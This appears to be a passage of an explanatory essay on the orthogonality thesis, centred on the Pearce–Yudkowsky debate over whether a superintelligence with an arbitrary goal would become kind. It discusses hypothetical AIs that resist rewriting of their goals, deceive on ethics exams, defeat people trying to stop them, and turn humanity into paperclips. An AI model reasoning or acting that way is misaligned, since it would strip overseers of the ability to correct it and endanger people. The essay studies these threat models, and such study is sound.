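# Would an arbitrarily built AI make people very happy or turn them into paperclips?

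## What is the question, and where does it come from?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people. Makers could leave an AI's goals to chance if every sufficiently intelligent machine came to care about people without being designed to. But if intelligence does nothing to improve a machine's goals, a clever machine with carelessly chosen goals could be a catastrophe. This dispute goes back at least to the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, later phrased it as whether arbitrarily constructed AIs "will make us super happy all the time or turn ...".

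### The exchange with Pearce

Yudkowsky put the question to the British philosopher David Pearce in the comments under the "Decision Theory FAQ", a long guide to the theory of rational choice. The guide was posted on 28 February 2013 to LessWrong (2013), a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces him as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that its designers have made safe and good for people. Pearce has long argued that we should use biotechnology to abolish involuntary suffering in humans and other animals, and then to raise well-being far above its present level.

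The argument began with the guide's example of rational choice, a woman called Jane who wants a hamburger. In the postings collected as HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce objects that Jane has ignored the cow's much stronger preference. In his view, an ideally rational agent would weigh every preference by its strength, whoever held it. Yudkowsky answered that a mind can know all about such preferences and have no interest in them. The discussion then moved to machines. Pearce held that a superintelligence that fully grasped what agony is like would have to be moved by it, since being disturbing is part of what agony is. Yudkowsky held that an AI could predict human feelings perfectly and go on making paperclips.

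Both nevertheless hoped for a future civilisation of very smart beings who are pretty happy most of the time. Yudkowsky doubted only that it was important for them to be blissful all of the time. He then added the question about arbitrary AIs, which he described as important and "policy-relevant".

Yudkowsky's own history shows why the question bears on policy. He read Pearce at sixteen and says he "used to be a Pearcean". The Superhappies, an alien species in his fiction who want to rid humanity of its suffering, come from that period. In an early mailing-list exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that if something is truly the moral thing to do, the reasoning that binds us to do it will also bind minds far beyond ours. Bostrom was not convinced. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that recognising what is good is different from being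 motivated to do it. He therefore wanted designers to build strong moral drives into any superintelligence, including a drive to value human survival highly.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong answer because designers would get the values wrong. A machine with a rigid definition of "human", he argued, might keep people alive for ever and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. He thought it better to build an AI that sought correct answers and to leave morality to it. He also thought that delay would probably make matters worse. His view of how minds work thus led him to favour building AI soon, without choosing its goals.

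He dates his change of mind to 2003, when he came to believe that the pull of happiness, which feels like a property of happiness itself, is the brain's way of representing its own motivation. A mind built differently could know the facts about happiness without feeling the pull. While growing up, he had accepted a duty to become as intelligent as possible as fast as possible, so that he could be as happy as possible. His change of mind freed him from that duty, and on reflection he found that he did not want to be super happy all the time. He still thinks that happiness is important, and that a universe of happiness is better than a universe of paperclips as a matter of truth rather than taste, but that an AI need not act on that truth.

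### Why paperclips

The usual source for the paperclip example is Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such an intellect could have serving humanity as its highest goal. It could equally have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would then resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom later describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, producing a machine that turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

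Who thought of it first is uncertain. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, about an intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. This is the earliest confirmed public mention. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August that year. These dates don't settle who was first, because authors submit conference papers months in advance and the two men knew each other's work. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to whoever could find it. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

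A paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It stands for any powerful AI whose goal is worthless to people. The example is deliberately worthless. According to the LessWrong entry, nobody is likely to build a machine for this goal, and paperclips arouse little fear or feeling, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A reader who hears of an AI that wrecks the world while curing cancer may start to weigh the cure against the damage, but extra paperclips offer no benefit to weigh.

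Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, states the definition mathematically. A utility function is a rule that assigns a score to each possible outcome. This agent's score is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent always takes the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The rule doesn't refer to people, but they enter the calculation because they are "made of atoms it can use for something else".

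Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal, and a more careful instruction would have prevented the disaster. Yudkowsky has since said that he had another failure in mind, in which the makers give the AI a reasonable goal but its internal processes produce a different one that looks random to humans. A more careful instruction would not prevent this. The AI might satisfy the resulting goal most efficiently by making a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip, which is why some writers now prefer the term "squiggle maximiser".

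### The terms of the dispute

Much of the confusion comes from the word "intelligence", which in ordinary speech can also suggest wisdom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent is intelligent to the extent that it is good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. Bostrom leaves open whether some goals are irrational. For example, a man who did not mind any agony he would suffer on a future Tuesday might well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

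A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Most people want money instrumentally and want to be free of pain for its own sake. An exchange on another mailing list, SL4, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip-making machine might start to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and eventually give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as instrumental, a way of holding papers together, as they are for human beings. For the imagined machine, paperclips are the final goal, so a better way of storing documents would give it no reason to stop making them.

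The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named after axes at right angles on a graph, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, stresses that the claim is about which designs are possible, and these include kind AIs. It does not predict what engineers will build or imply that all goals are equally good.

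Moral convergence is the opposing claim, that sufficiently capable minds come to share good final goals, such as the happiness of all who can feel. In Arbital's example of what this claim predicts, an AI built to make paperclips would think the goal over, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. Pearce refers in his postings to his own "Convergence Thesis", and finds some version of it more credible if superintelligence turns out to be our biological descendants, who edit and improve themselves, than if it arises in machines.

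The weakest form of the orthogonality thesis, that AIs are not "automatically nice", is easy to accept. Yudkowsky included this claim when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for worry he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with it but found the statements that accompanied it too full of jargon to judge. But AIs could still usually be nice without being automatically nice, so accepting the claim doesn't settle how an arbitrarily built AI would be likely to treat people.

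An arbitrarily constructed AI is a capable AI whose makers either didn't try to give it final goals that are good for people, or tried and failed, even if they were careful. Makers who didn't try may never have thought about goals, or may have wanted something else, such as profit or a high score on a test. "Arbitrarily" doesn't mean that the goal was chosen at random.

### What an answer would need

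Yudkowsky's question contains four separate questions. The first is whether understanding brings good goals with it, which is what he and Pearce were arguing about. If it does, an AI may end up with good goals even if its makers were careless. If it doesn't, the second question is what an AI with an arbitrary goal would do to the people around it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer this, because it is only the claim that such an AI could exist.

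"Super happy all the time" sounds like a good result, but Yudkowsky decided that he did not want it. Even someone who accepts moral convergence has to ask whether the goals on which minds converge would suit human beings. Which goals AI systems are likely to have is an empirical question. Engineers build these systems with particular methods and data, which may favour some goals heavily over others. A survey of all possible minds would be little help in predicting which ones a company will produce.

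The question also covers only two of several possible outcomes. An AI might leave people alone. Another of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which gives it no obvious reason to harm people elsewhere. Whether it would leave them alone depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. Some writers have suggested that even a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few stars as part of a bargain, but others think this is wishful thinking.

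An AI might also keep people in an altered form. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. A machine with that technology could make people content by changing them rather than their circumstances. The 2003 paper warns of a related "false utopia", which looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes a future with neither constant bliss nor paperclips, in which civilisation is full of strange and varied intelligences, "most of them happy most of the time". That is close to what Pearce and Yudkowsky both said they hoped for.

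Another possibility is that the AI replaces people with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, also called utilitronium or orgasmium. Pearce doubts that a superintelligence with a full grasp of conscious experience would turn humans into paperclips, but he writes that it might "optimise us into orgasmium or utilitronium", which he concedes is not human-friendliness in any orthodox sense. So even if Pearce is right about how understanding conscious experience would affect a superintelligence, it might create a great deal of happiness but leave no people.

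The worst outcome is that an AI makes people suffer. Pearce thinks that a "narrow" superintelligence, one with no insight into what experience is like, could convert humans and cows into paperclips "or worse, dolorium", his word for the opposite of hedonium. An AI could make people suffer without being cruel. In an early example of Yudkowsky's, designers who want humanity to survive build a machine that makes people miserable by keeping them alive for ever and forbidding them to relieve their boredom.

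## Would any mind that understood happiness come to pursue it?

Pearce doubts that a superintelligence would turn people into paperclips, because of what it would know. He imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that understands both the physical facts about the world and what it is like to be each creature in it.

### Pearce's argument

Pearce made his case in scattered replies to other people. Put in order, the postings on HedWeb give this argument:

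1. A superintelligence understands the world, and what experiences are like is part of the world. A mind without this knowledge is ignorant of something fundamental.
2. To know what an experience is like, a mind must have it. Someone who works out the mechanics of a bat's echolocation still doesn't know what echolocation is like for the bat.
3. Agony is bad and bliss is good by their very nature, for whoever has them.
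4. It makes no difference whose agony it is. The feeling that one's own experiences matter most is an illusion.
5. A full-spectrum superintelligence would therefore want to prevent agony, and to bring about bliss, wherever it could.

Pearce argues that masochists are not an exception to the claim that agony is bad for everyone. He says that painful treatment in certain rituals makes a masochist's brain release its own opioids, which are intensely rewarding, and that a masochist given an opioid-blocking drug stops enjoying the treatment. He adds that nobody enjoys being waterboarded or panicking uncontrollably.

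Pearce's case for treating everyone's agony alike starts from a woman who is tempted to raid her pension savings. She can't feel the wishes of the old woman she will become, but it would be irrational to ignore them for that reason. He thinks it would be just as irrational for her to ignore the wishes of a slave or a cow because she can't feel those. He thinks natural selection gave us the illusion that we are the centre of the universe because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes. A few people, called mirror-touch synaesthetes, feel in their own bodies what they see happening to others. Pearce says such people could not run a slaughterhouse or a death camp, because harming others would be like harming themselves. He expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to have this ability in a far more general form.

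The pension example shows only that the woman, who already cares what happens to her, should apply this concern to the whole of her life. It gives a mind without such concern no reason to acquire it. The synaesthetes do have a reason to stop other people's pain, but they could also escape it by looking away, and a machine that could edit itself might switch the ability off.

### The man who loved paperclips

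Pearce also tried to work out how paperclips could come to matter to anyone. He imagined turning a man into a paperclip fanatic who would find them sublime. Experimenters might use conditioning, indoctrination, electrodes in the brain's reward centres, and imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees.

His passion would depend on nerve connections between his brain's pleasure and pain centres and the parts of the cortex that represent paperclips. If a surgeon cut those connections, or drugs blocked his dopamine and opioids, paperclips would stop seeming valuable. A man clever enough to convert the world into paperclips would have to learn this neuroscience. He would then see that the value he had found in paperclips came from his own pleasure circuits, and Pearce thinks he would grow out of his obsession. Pearce thinks agony and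 bliss are different because they are not attached to any outside object, so no similar discovery could show that their value came from somewhere else.

But someone can learn that a drug would end a passion without taking the drug. Parents who learn that love for their children depends on brain chemistry don't usually stop loving them, and the fanatic might read the neuroscience and still refuse the surgery. The argument would also apply to friendship, knowledge and justice, which presumably seem valuable to us through the same circuits. A person who understood the brain would have to give them up too, except as sources of pleasure. Pearce might accept this, since he thinks nothing could matter to anyone without pleasure and pain.

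Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that Pearce had described the wrong kind of mind. Pearce's fanatic makes paperclips because of how they make him feel, whereas the machine that worried Yudkowsky would make them without having any feelings about them.

### How the machine would work

Yudkowsky explained in the thread how such a machine would choose what to do:

1. It builds a model of the world. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight to begin with, and adjusts the weights as observations come in.
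2. For each action open to it, it uses the model to predict the possible outcomes and how likely each one is.
3. It works out how many paperclips to expect from each action.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected number.
5. It treats any change to its own program as one more action, and scores that change in the same way.

The score for an action *a* is

Σ P(*w* | *a*) × N(*w*)

where P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *w* if the machine takes action *a*, N(*w*) is the number of paperclips in that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

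Suppose that opening a factory would certainly produce a million paperclips. If the machine instead rewrote itself to seek happiness, there would be a one in ten chance of a thousand paperclips, and otherwise none, because a happiness-seeker has little use for them. The expected number of paperclips is 1,000,000 for the factory and 100 for the rewrite, so the machine opens the factory. Learning more about happiness may improve its estimates of both numbers, but it would still compare the options only by expected paperclips.

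Yudkowsky's machine chooses actions by forecasting their results, and it would work the same way if it had never felt pleasure or pain. These feelings matter to animals partly because they reinforce behaviour, so an animal tends to repeat whatever led to a reward. The machine also doesn't need to believe that paperclips are important. If someone asked it to justify its goal, it would answer only if doing so led to more paperclips, and it would choose its answer for the same reason.

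This construction contradicts Pearce's premise that a mind must have an experience to know what matters about it. The machine needs only a model that predicts what people in agony will do and what they would give up to make it stop. A good enough model would even predict that Pearce will write papers about how hard it is to put the appeal of happiness into words. Yudkowsky thinks a machine with such a model would have nothing left to find out.

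Pearce could reply that the machine doesn't fully understand agony because it doesn't know what agony is like. Yudkowsky answered that this definition of understanding must apply to both sides. If understanding a feeling requires being motivated by it, then Pearce doesn't understand a paperclip maximiser, since he isn't motivated to make paperclips. More importantly, a machine would not gain that sort of understanding just by getting better at predicting and controlling the world. To show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, Pearce would have to explain how knowing a fact could determine a mind's actions regardless of how the mind was built, or deny that a superintelligence could work out how many paperclips each action leads to. If it can work that out, an engineer can connect the calculation to its motors so that it takes the actions that produce the most paperclips.

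Pearce thought that a machine ignorant of agony would not deserve to be called superintelligent. He compared it to an inventor who is building a perpetual motion machine and supposedly "could" grasp the second law of thermodynamics. An inventor who really grasped the law would stop, and Pearce wrote that a paperclip maximiser consumed by unbearable agony would stop too. But the inventor would stop because he had learned that his machine could never run, whereas a maximiser would not learn from agony that its factory will fail to make paperclips.

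Pearce was also unsure that a feeling of "clippiness", with a value separate from pleasure, could exist. He accepted that if it did, humans were partly ignorant too, and suggested that they could add something to their brains to experience it. He then asked how a person with both feelings would choose between bliss and clippiness, and admitted that he was floundering.

### Titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took up the argument again in the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replacing the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. *Orthogonality*, part of that companion, describes a person who must sell large numbers of these cubes to feed a family. This person may find cubes dull, but will not stop making them unless some other work pays as well. A mind can therefore make cubes efficiently without any interest in them. Yudkowsky and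 Soares argue that for every mind that could work out how to make cubes for pay, another mind is possible in which the same calculations control action directly. That second mind could get the top score on a written ethics exam without its answers having any influence on what it did.

The new version is useful because it starts from an ability that nobody doubts. At work, people plan every day for things they don't care about. But Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that the ability to plan can exist without the motives that accompany it in people. A human engineer's skill may depend on curiosity, pride and fear of failure, and someone who lost all of these might be a poor engineer. That would be a problem for building the cube-maker out of a human brain, but it is less of a problem for a machine, whose designers can use whatever makes it plan well.

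Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the intuition behind Pearce's argument. According to *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, from If Anyone Builds It, many people think they are calling the cube-maker stupid, as if it had failed to notice that anyone who really knows happiness must choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a human who spent life making cubes could probably be talked out of it, because humans look for meaning and joy. The machine doesn't look for either, and it correctly concludes that happiness is not a cube and that rewriting itself to seek happiness would not produce more cubes. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about boredom, which the machine would not feel unless something in its construction produced it.

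Some readers find it hard to believe that a machine would have only one goal. For them, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest imagining an AI with many complicated preferences, nearly all of which it can satisfy with the energy of a few stars. If it would use the remaining stars to make cubes, however slight that preference, the argument still holds.

### Can a mind model a feeling without having it?

Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the 2013 exchange, gave the clearest statement of what Pearce and Yudkowsky were disputing. He separated two questions. One is whether suffering can exist without the urge to end it. The other is whether a mind must experience what a creature experiences to know all the facts about it. Pearce's argument works only if suffering always comes with that urge and complete knowledge requires experience. If he is wrong about either, a mind could know everything about cows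 and have no wish to help them. Bensinger pointed out that these are questions for philosophy of mind and computer science, and that settling whether moral claims are objectively true would not answer them. He was sceptical that conscious experience exists in the sense Pearce intended, but he thought Pearce might be right that feelings necessarily motivate whoever has them.

Another participant offered the psychopath as a counterexample, someone who understands very well what other people feel and doesn't care. Pearce agreed with much of this. He wrote on HedWeb that a psychopath knows his victims suffer and can often predict other people's behaviour better than they can themselves. But Pearce thinks a psychopath can't represent their suffering as though it were his own, and he regards this as a serious gap in the psychopath's knowledge. If Pearce is right about the rest, the gap doesn't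 stop the psychopath from predicting or manipulating people, and those are the abilities that would make a machine dangerous.

In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2026), Pearce writes that anyone who understood suicidal despair or cluster headaches in more than a detached, abstract way would go insane. He thinks people can study suffering at length only because they don't deeply understand it, and wonders what mixture of knowledge and ignorance would make a researcher most productive. If detached knowledge is better for getting work done, then a machine under pressure to be capable doesn't need the deeper understanding.

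The answer is less clear if a machine needs extremely accurate predictions. One participant argued that a sufficiently detailed model of a person in pain would itself be in pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, but noted that a model can often take short cuts. His example was the Goodstein sequence, a list of numbers that may grow enormously but always ends at zero. A program that prints "0" gives the right final number without calculating the others. Similarly, a machine might predict that a man will pull his hand out of a fire without reproducing what goes on in his brain. Where no short cut would do, a paperclip maximiser might well create models that suffer, because it would have no reason to avoid it.

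So a paperclip maximiser could contain real agony and still do nothing about it. A simulated person in pain would be there to supply predictions, and that person's wish for the pain to stop would have no effect unless the machine's design let it affect the choice of actions. Even if Bensinger's questions were answered in Pearce's favour, Pearce would also need the feeling to reach whatever part of the machine makes the decisions. He assumes that it would, because he thinks of a superintelligence as a single subject in which all experiences come together, but a designer who only wanted accurate predictions would have no reason to build it that way.

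### Wanting and liking

Experiments can help answer whether feelings necessarily motivate whoever has them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews decades of research on the difference between "wanting" a reward (being drawn to seek it) and "liking" it (enjoying it). In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge did too, until experiments on rats changed their minds.

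The experimenters judged pleasure from the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. When the experimenters destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, the rats never ate, drank, or sought any other reward on their own. But they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution was put directly into their mouths, and they could learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats more eager for food without making them enjoy it more.

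Studies of people show a similar pattern. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure or arousal they could detect. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

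Pleasure seems to depend on different chemistry from wanting. Researchers have found several small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain where opioids and some other chemicals increase signs of enjoyment, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that wanting and liking can occur separately, but argues that wanting usually follows the value of the reward and that the exceptions often involve drugs or other interference with the dopamine system.

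Pearce knew about this research and used it to argue against Yudkowsky, who had explained the appeal of happiness as the brain's way of representing its own motivation. Pearce asked whether this meant that a mind without motivation couldn't feel bliss, and pointed out that heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire. Yudkowsky said he was reaching the limits of what he could be confident about. He suggested that heroin users do want the bliss again afterwards, and that a being incapable of any desire would also be incapable of happiness. The rats are some evidence against the second suggestion, if their facial expressions reliably indicate pleasure. Pearce may therefore be right that happiness is more than the brain's representation of its own motivation.

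But if so, his larger argument is much weaker, because it requires a mind that knows bliss to pursue it. The rats apparently enjoyed sugar without making any effort to get it, and the cocaine users pursued something that gave them no pleasure they could notice. Damaged rats and drug users are very different from a superintelligence, and the rats pursued nothing at all rather than some other goal. Still, if pleasure and pursuit depend on partly separate mechanisms even in animals that evolved with both, an engineer could probably build a machine that pursues goals without feeling pleasure. This research therefore favors Yudkowsky's view of what arbitrary AIs would do.

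Pain is a better case for Pearce. People with pain asymbolia can tell that something is painful but hardly react to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes a classic 1928 report describing a woman who barely responded when the investigators pricked, pinched or struck her, and who never tried to avoid them. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (Prueitt, Sezer and Sacchet, 2025) discusses less extreme examples. Some patients with depression or dissociative disorders say that their pain is present but distant, and some advanced meditators report being fully aware of pain without distress.

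These cases show that the sensation of pain can occur without its badness. Pearce can accept that, because by "agony" he means the distress as well as the sensation, and none of these people is in severe distress without minding it. The cases therefore don't refute his claim that nobody can be in agony and not mind, although the claim may hold partly because we wouldn't call a state agony if the person in it didn't mind.

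Prueitt and colleagues' account of pain suggests why the claim might not extend to other minds. They argue that pain is a command from the body to adapt some part of itself that feels under threat. On theories of this kind, pain motivates people as long as they accept their body's authority, just as an order motivates a soldier who accepts the officer's authority. A civilian can understand the same order and have no inclination to obey it. If such theories are right, a machine could likewise understand a person's pain without any inclination to act on it.

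### Machines that feel nothing

Pearce accepted that some powerful machines might not be kind. He warned that a "narrow" superintelligence might make paperclips out of people, and in 2013 he said he was not dismissing the problem of making AI friendly. Later in the same exchange, he suggested treating biological minds that feel pleasure and pain separately from hypothetical paperclip maximisers. He still struggled to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but he agreed that if one was feasible, the orthogonality thesis was most likely true.

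In his recent writing, Pearce concedes much more, because he thinks no ordinary digital computer will ever feel anything. A person's sights, sounds and feelings belong to one unified experience, and in an interview published as *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he says he believes this unity depends on quantum effects in the brain. He asks us to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a tiny speck of experience and running the same program. However fast or complicated the program was, he argues, the specks would never join up into a mind. He concludes that digital AIs are "zombies" with no access to the badness of suffering. He still believes that this badness is an objective feature of the world, contrary to what he takes the orthogonality thesis to imply. But a zombie superintelligence, he says, could fill the world with hedonium or its opposite without understanding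 what it was doing.

In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce (2026) told a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley that "digital mind is an oxymoron". He thinks people are creating alien intelligences but not alien minds. He advised the audience to believe him only if experiments on the physics of the brain support his view, and he admits on HedWeb that he may be "catastrophically wrong".

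Companies are building advanced AI on digital computers. If Pearce is right about those computers, his argument that understanding leads to kindness doesn't apply to anything these companies make. If a government asked whether it could safely leave an AI's goals to chance, he and Yudkowsky would give much the same answer, though for different reasons. Pearce's argument would still apply to the superintelligence he expects, which *The Biointelligence Explosion* describes as coming from humans who rewrite their own genes with the help of narrow AI.

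Pearce could take back part of the concession by arguing that unfeeling machines will never be capable enough to do much harm, but he says on HedWeb that he is very cautious about setting any upper limit to "zombie" intelligence. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player and, by his account, feels nothing. He refuses to call such machines full-spectrum superintelligences because he thinks they will never explore the varieties of conscious experience. But a machine doesn't need to do that to build factories or defeat people who try to stop it.

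But Pearce may be wrong about computers, and some future AIs may have feelings. Many experts take this possibility seriously. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25% in 2023. That same year, a group of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers found no obvious technological barrier to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream theories. A conscious AI could meet Pearce's condition for knowing what agony is like. But it might still feel nothing when other people suffered, or its feelings might not affect its decisions. To prevent this, its makers would have to make it feel for everyone else who suffers and make those feelings guide its choices, which would amount to choosing its goals with care.

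## Would moral reasoning or reflection correct an arbitrary goal?

People sometimes change their goals by thinking about them. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops valuing money above everything else, and most readers think he is better for it. Even a machine that felt nothing might work out that paperclips are not worth making. If every sufficiently intelligent machine reasoned its way to a good goal, a careless choice of goal would do little lasting harm.

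The orthogonality thesis seems to rule out moral reasoning or reflection correcting an arbitrary goal, but people use that name for three different claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### Possible, efficient and likely

What Arbital calls the weak form of the thesis is only that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be any less efficient than other minds, so one that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as one that made them only for pay, like the seller of titanium cubes. The strong form would be false if, for example, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to be too unintelligent to notice that they are pointless.

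Neither form of the thesis implies the much stronger claim that engineers are likely to build minds with goals like this. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

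Critics complain that defenders of the thesis switch between these claims. An anonymous commenter on the Arbital entry says that people defend a version that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible, and may not notice the switch. The word "orthogonal" makes this easier, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". A very tall person can weigh very little, even though height and weight are correlated. Likewise, a brilliant paperclip maximiser could be possible even if nearly all brilliant machines were kind.

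### How far the arguments reach

One argument starts from the number of possible minds. If a million ones and zeros are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so a claim that every one of these minds has some property has an enormous number of chances to be false. This is a good reason to stop thinking of AI as a single new kind of person, but it proves very little about goals, because a claim can be true of every case no matter how many cases there are. As the commenter on Arbital pointed out, no whole number breaks down into primes in two different ways, even though there are infinitely many whole numbers.

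A sceptic could use the same argument to show that somewhere there is a brilliant mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. We would expect such a mind to be weak, because its bad arithmetic would ruin its plans. Perhaps wanting paperclips is a similar mistake and would also make a mind weak.

Arbital argues that a mind with bad arithmetic would also be bad at other tasks, such as designing factories that stay up, but a mind that wants paperclips would not be. It has the same reasons to learn physics as a mind that wants people to be happy, because physics is useful for both goals. A mind also tends to correct its mistaken beliefs. If it thinks the sky is probably green, it can see that a camera would settle the question, and it has a reason to look. But a paperclip maximiser has no reason to let a camera reading decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since that would not lead to more of them. The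 argument works unless there are moral facts that a mind must get right in order to plan well, as it must get arithmetic right.

Another argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. "It is sunny" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add something like "it is better to be warm". A paperclip maximiser only has to answer questions of fact, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. It can answer these as well as anyone, and it doesn't hold a mistaken opinion about the value of human life, because it never considers the matter. So building one would not show that morality is merely a matter of taste.

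Hume's distinction supports part of the strong form, because it suggests that a mind can rank outcomes differently from us and still predict them just as well. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's further view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone. Bostrom points out that even if some beliefs can motivate, a sufficiently powerful desire could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent machine might never acquire them. He adds that such a machine might have nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

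### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky and others argue that a mind could keep an arbitrary goal even when it was able to examine and rewrite itself, a property called reflective stability. In their example, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he can see that more people would die if he took it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser likewise refuses to rewrite itself as a happiness-seeker, because it can see that fewer paperclips would be made if it did.

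The Gandhi story shows that an agent would try to keep its goal, but not that it could become extremely powerful while doing so. The commenter on Arbital gave the example of circular preferences. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might want to stay that way, but anyone could take its money by charging a little for each swap. Its preferences would limit its power. A goal of making paperclips doesn't obviously cause such a problem, but the story alone can't rule one out.

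AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, pursues rewards as well as any agent could, up to a constant, and works with any reward signal its designers give it. No real computer could run it, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's powers trying to design a smaller one that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and every reason to succeed. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, but he doesn't claim to have proved that we could build such agents.

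AIXI can pursue only goals defined by what its own sensors report, so it can't have goals about diamonds or people as such. Researchers have also described agents that can reason about rewriting themselves and would keep whatever goal they started with. According to Arbital, in early 2017 these agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. A statement of size ten could take about 2^1024 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These designs therefore show that such minds are possible in principle, but provide little evidence about whether they can be efficient. Someone who expects every practical AI to become kind could still argue that only kind goals allow the shortcuts needed for efficiency, although nobody has given a reason to think so.

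None of this tells us which goals engineers are likely to produce. For that we would need to know how they train their machines.

### Moral truths

The main philosophical case against orthogonality has three premises:

1. Moral realism: there are moral truths, which don't depend on anyone's opinions or goals.
2. Discovery: any sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what they are.
3. Motivation: any sufficiently intelligent mind that knew them would act on them.

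Häggström (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. If moral realism is true, an AI could plausibly discover moral truths. A machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know a great deal about prime numbers, which nobody can see or touch, and it might discover moral truths by similar reasoning. A moral realist can also point to a hypothetical man who doesn't mind future agony as long as it falls on a Tuesday. If he thought hard enough, he might realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the agony will be.

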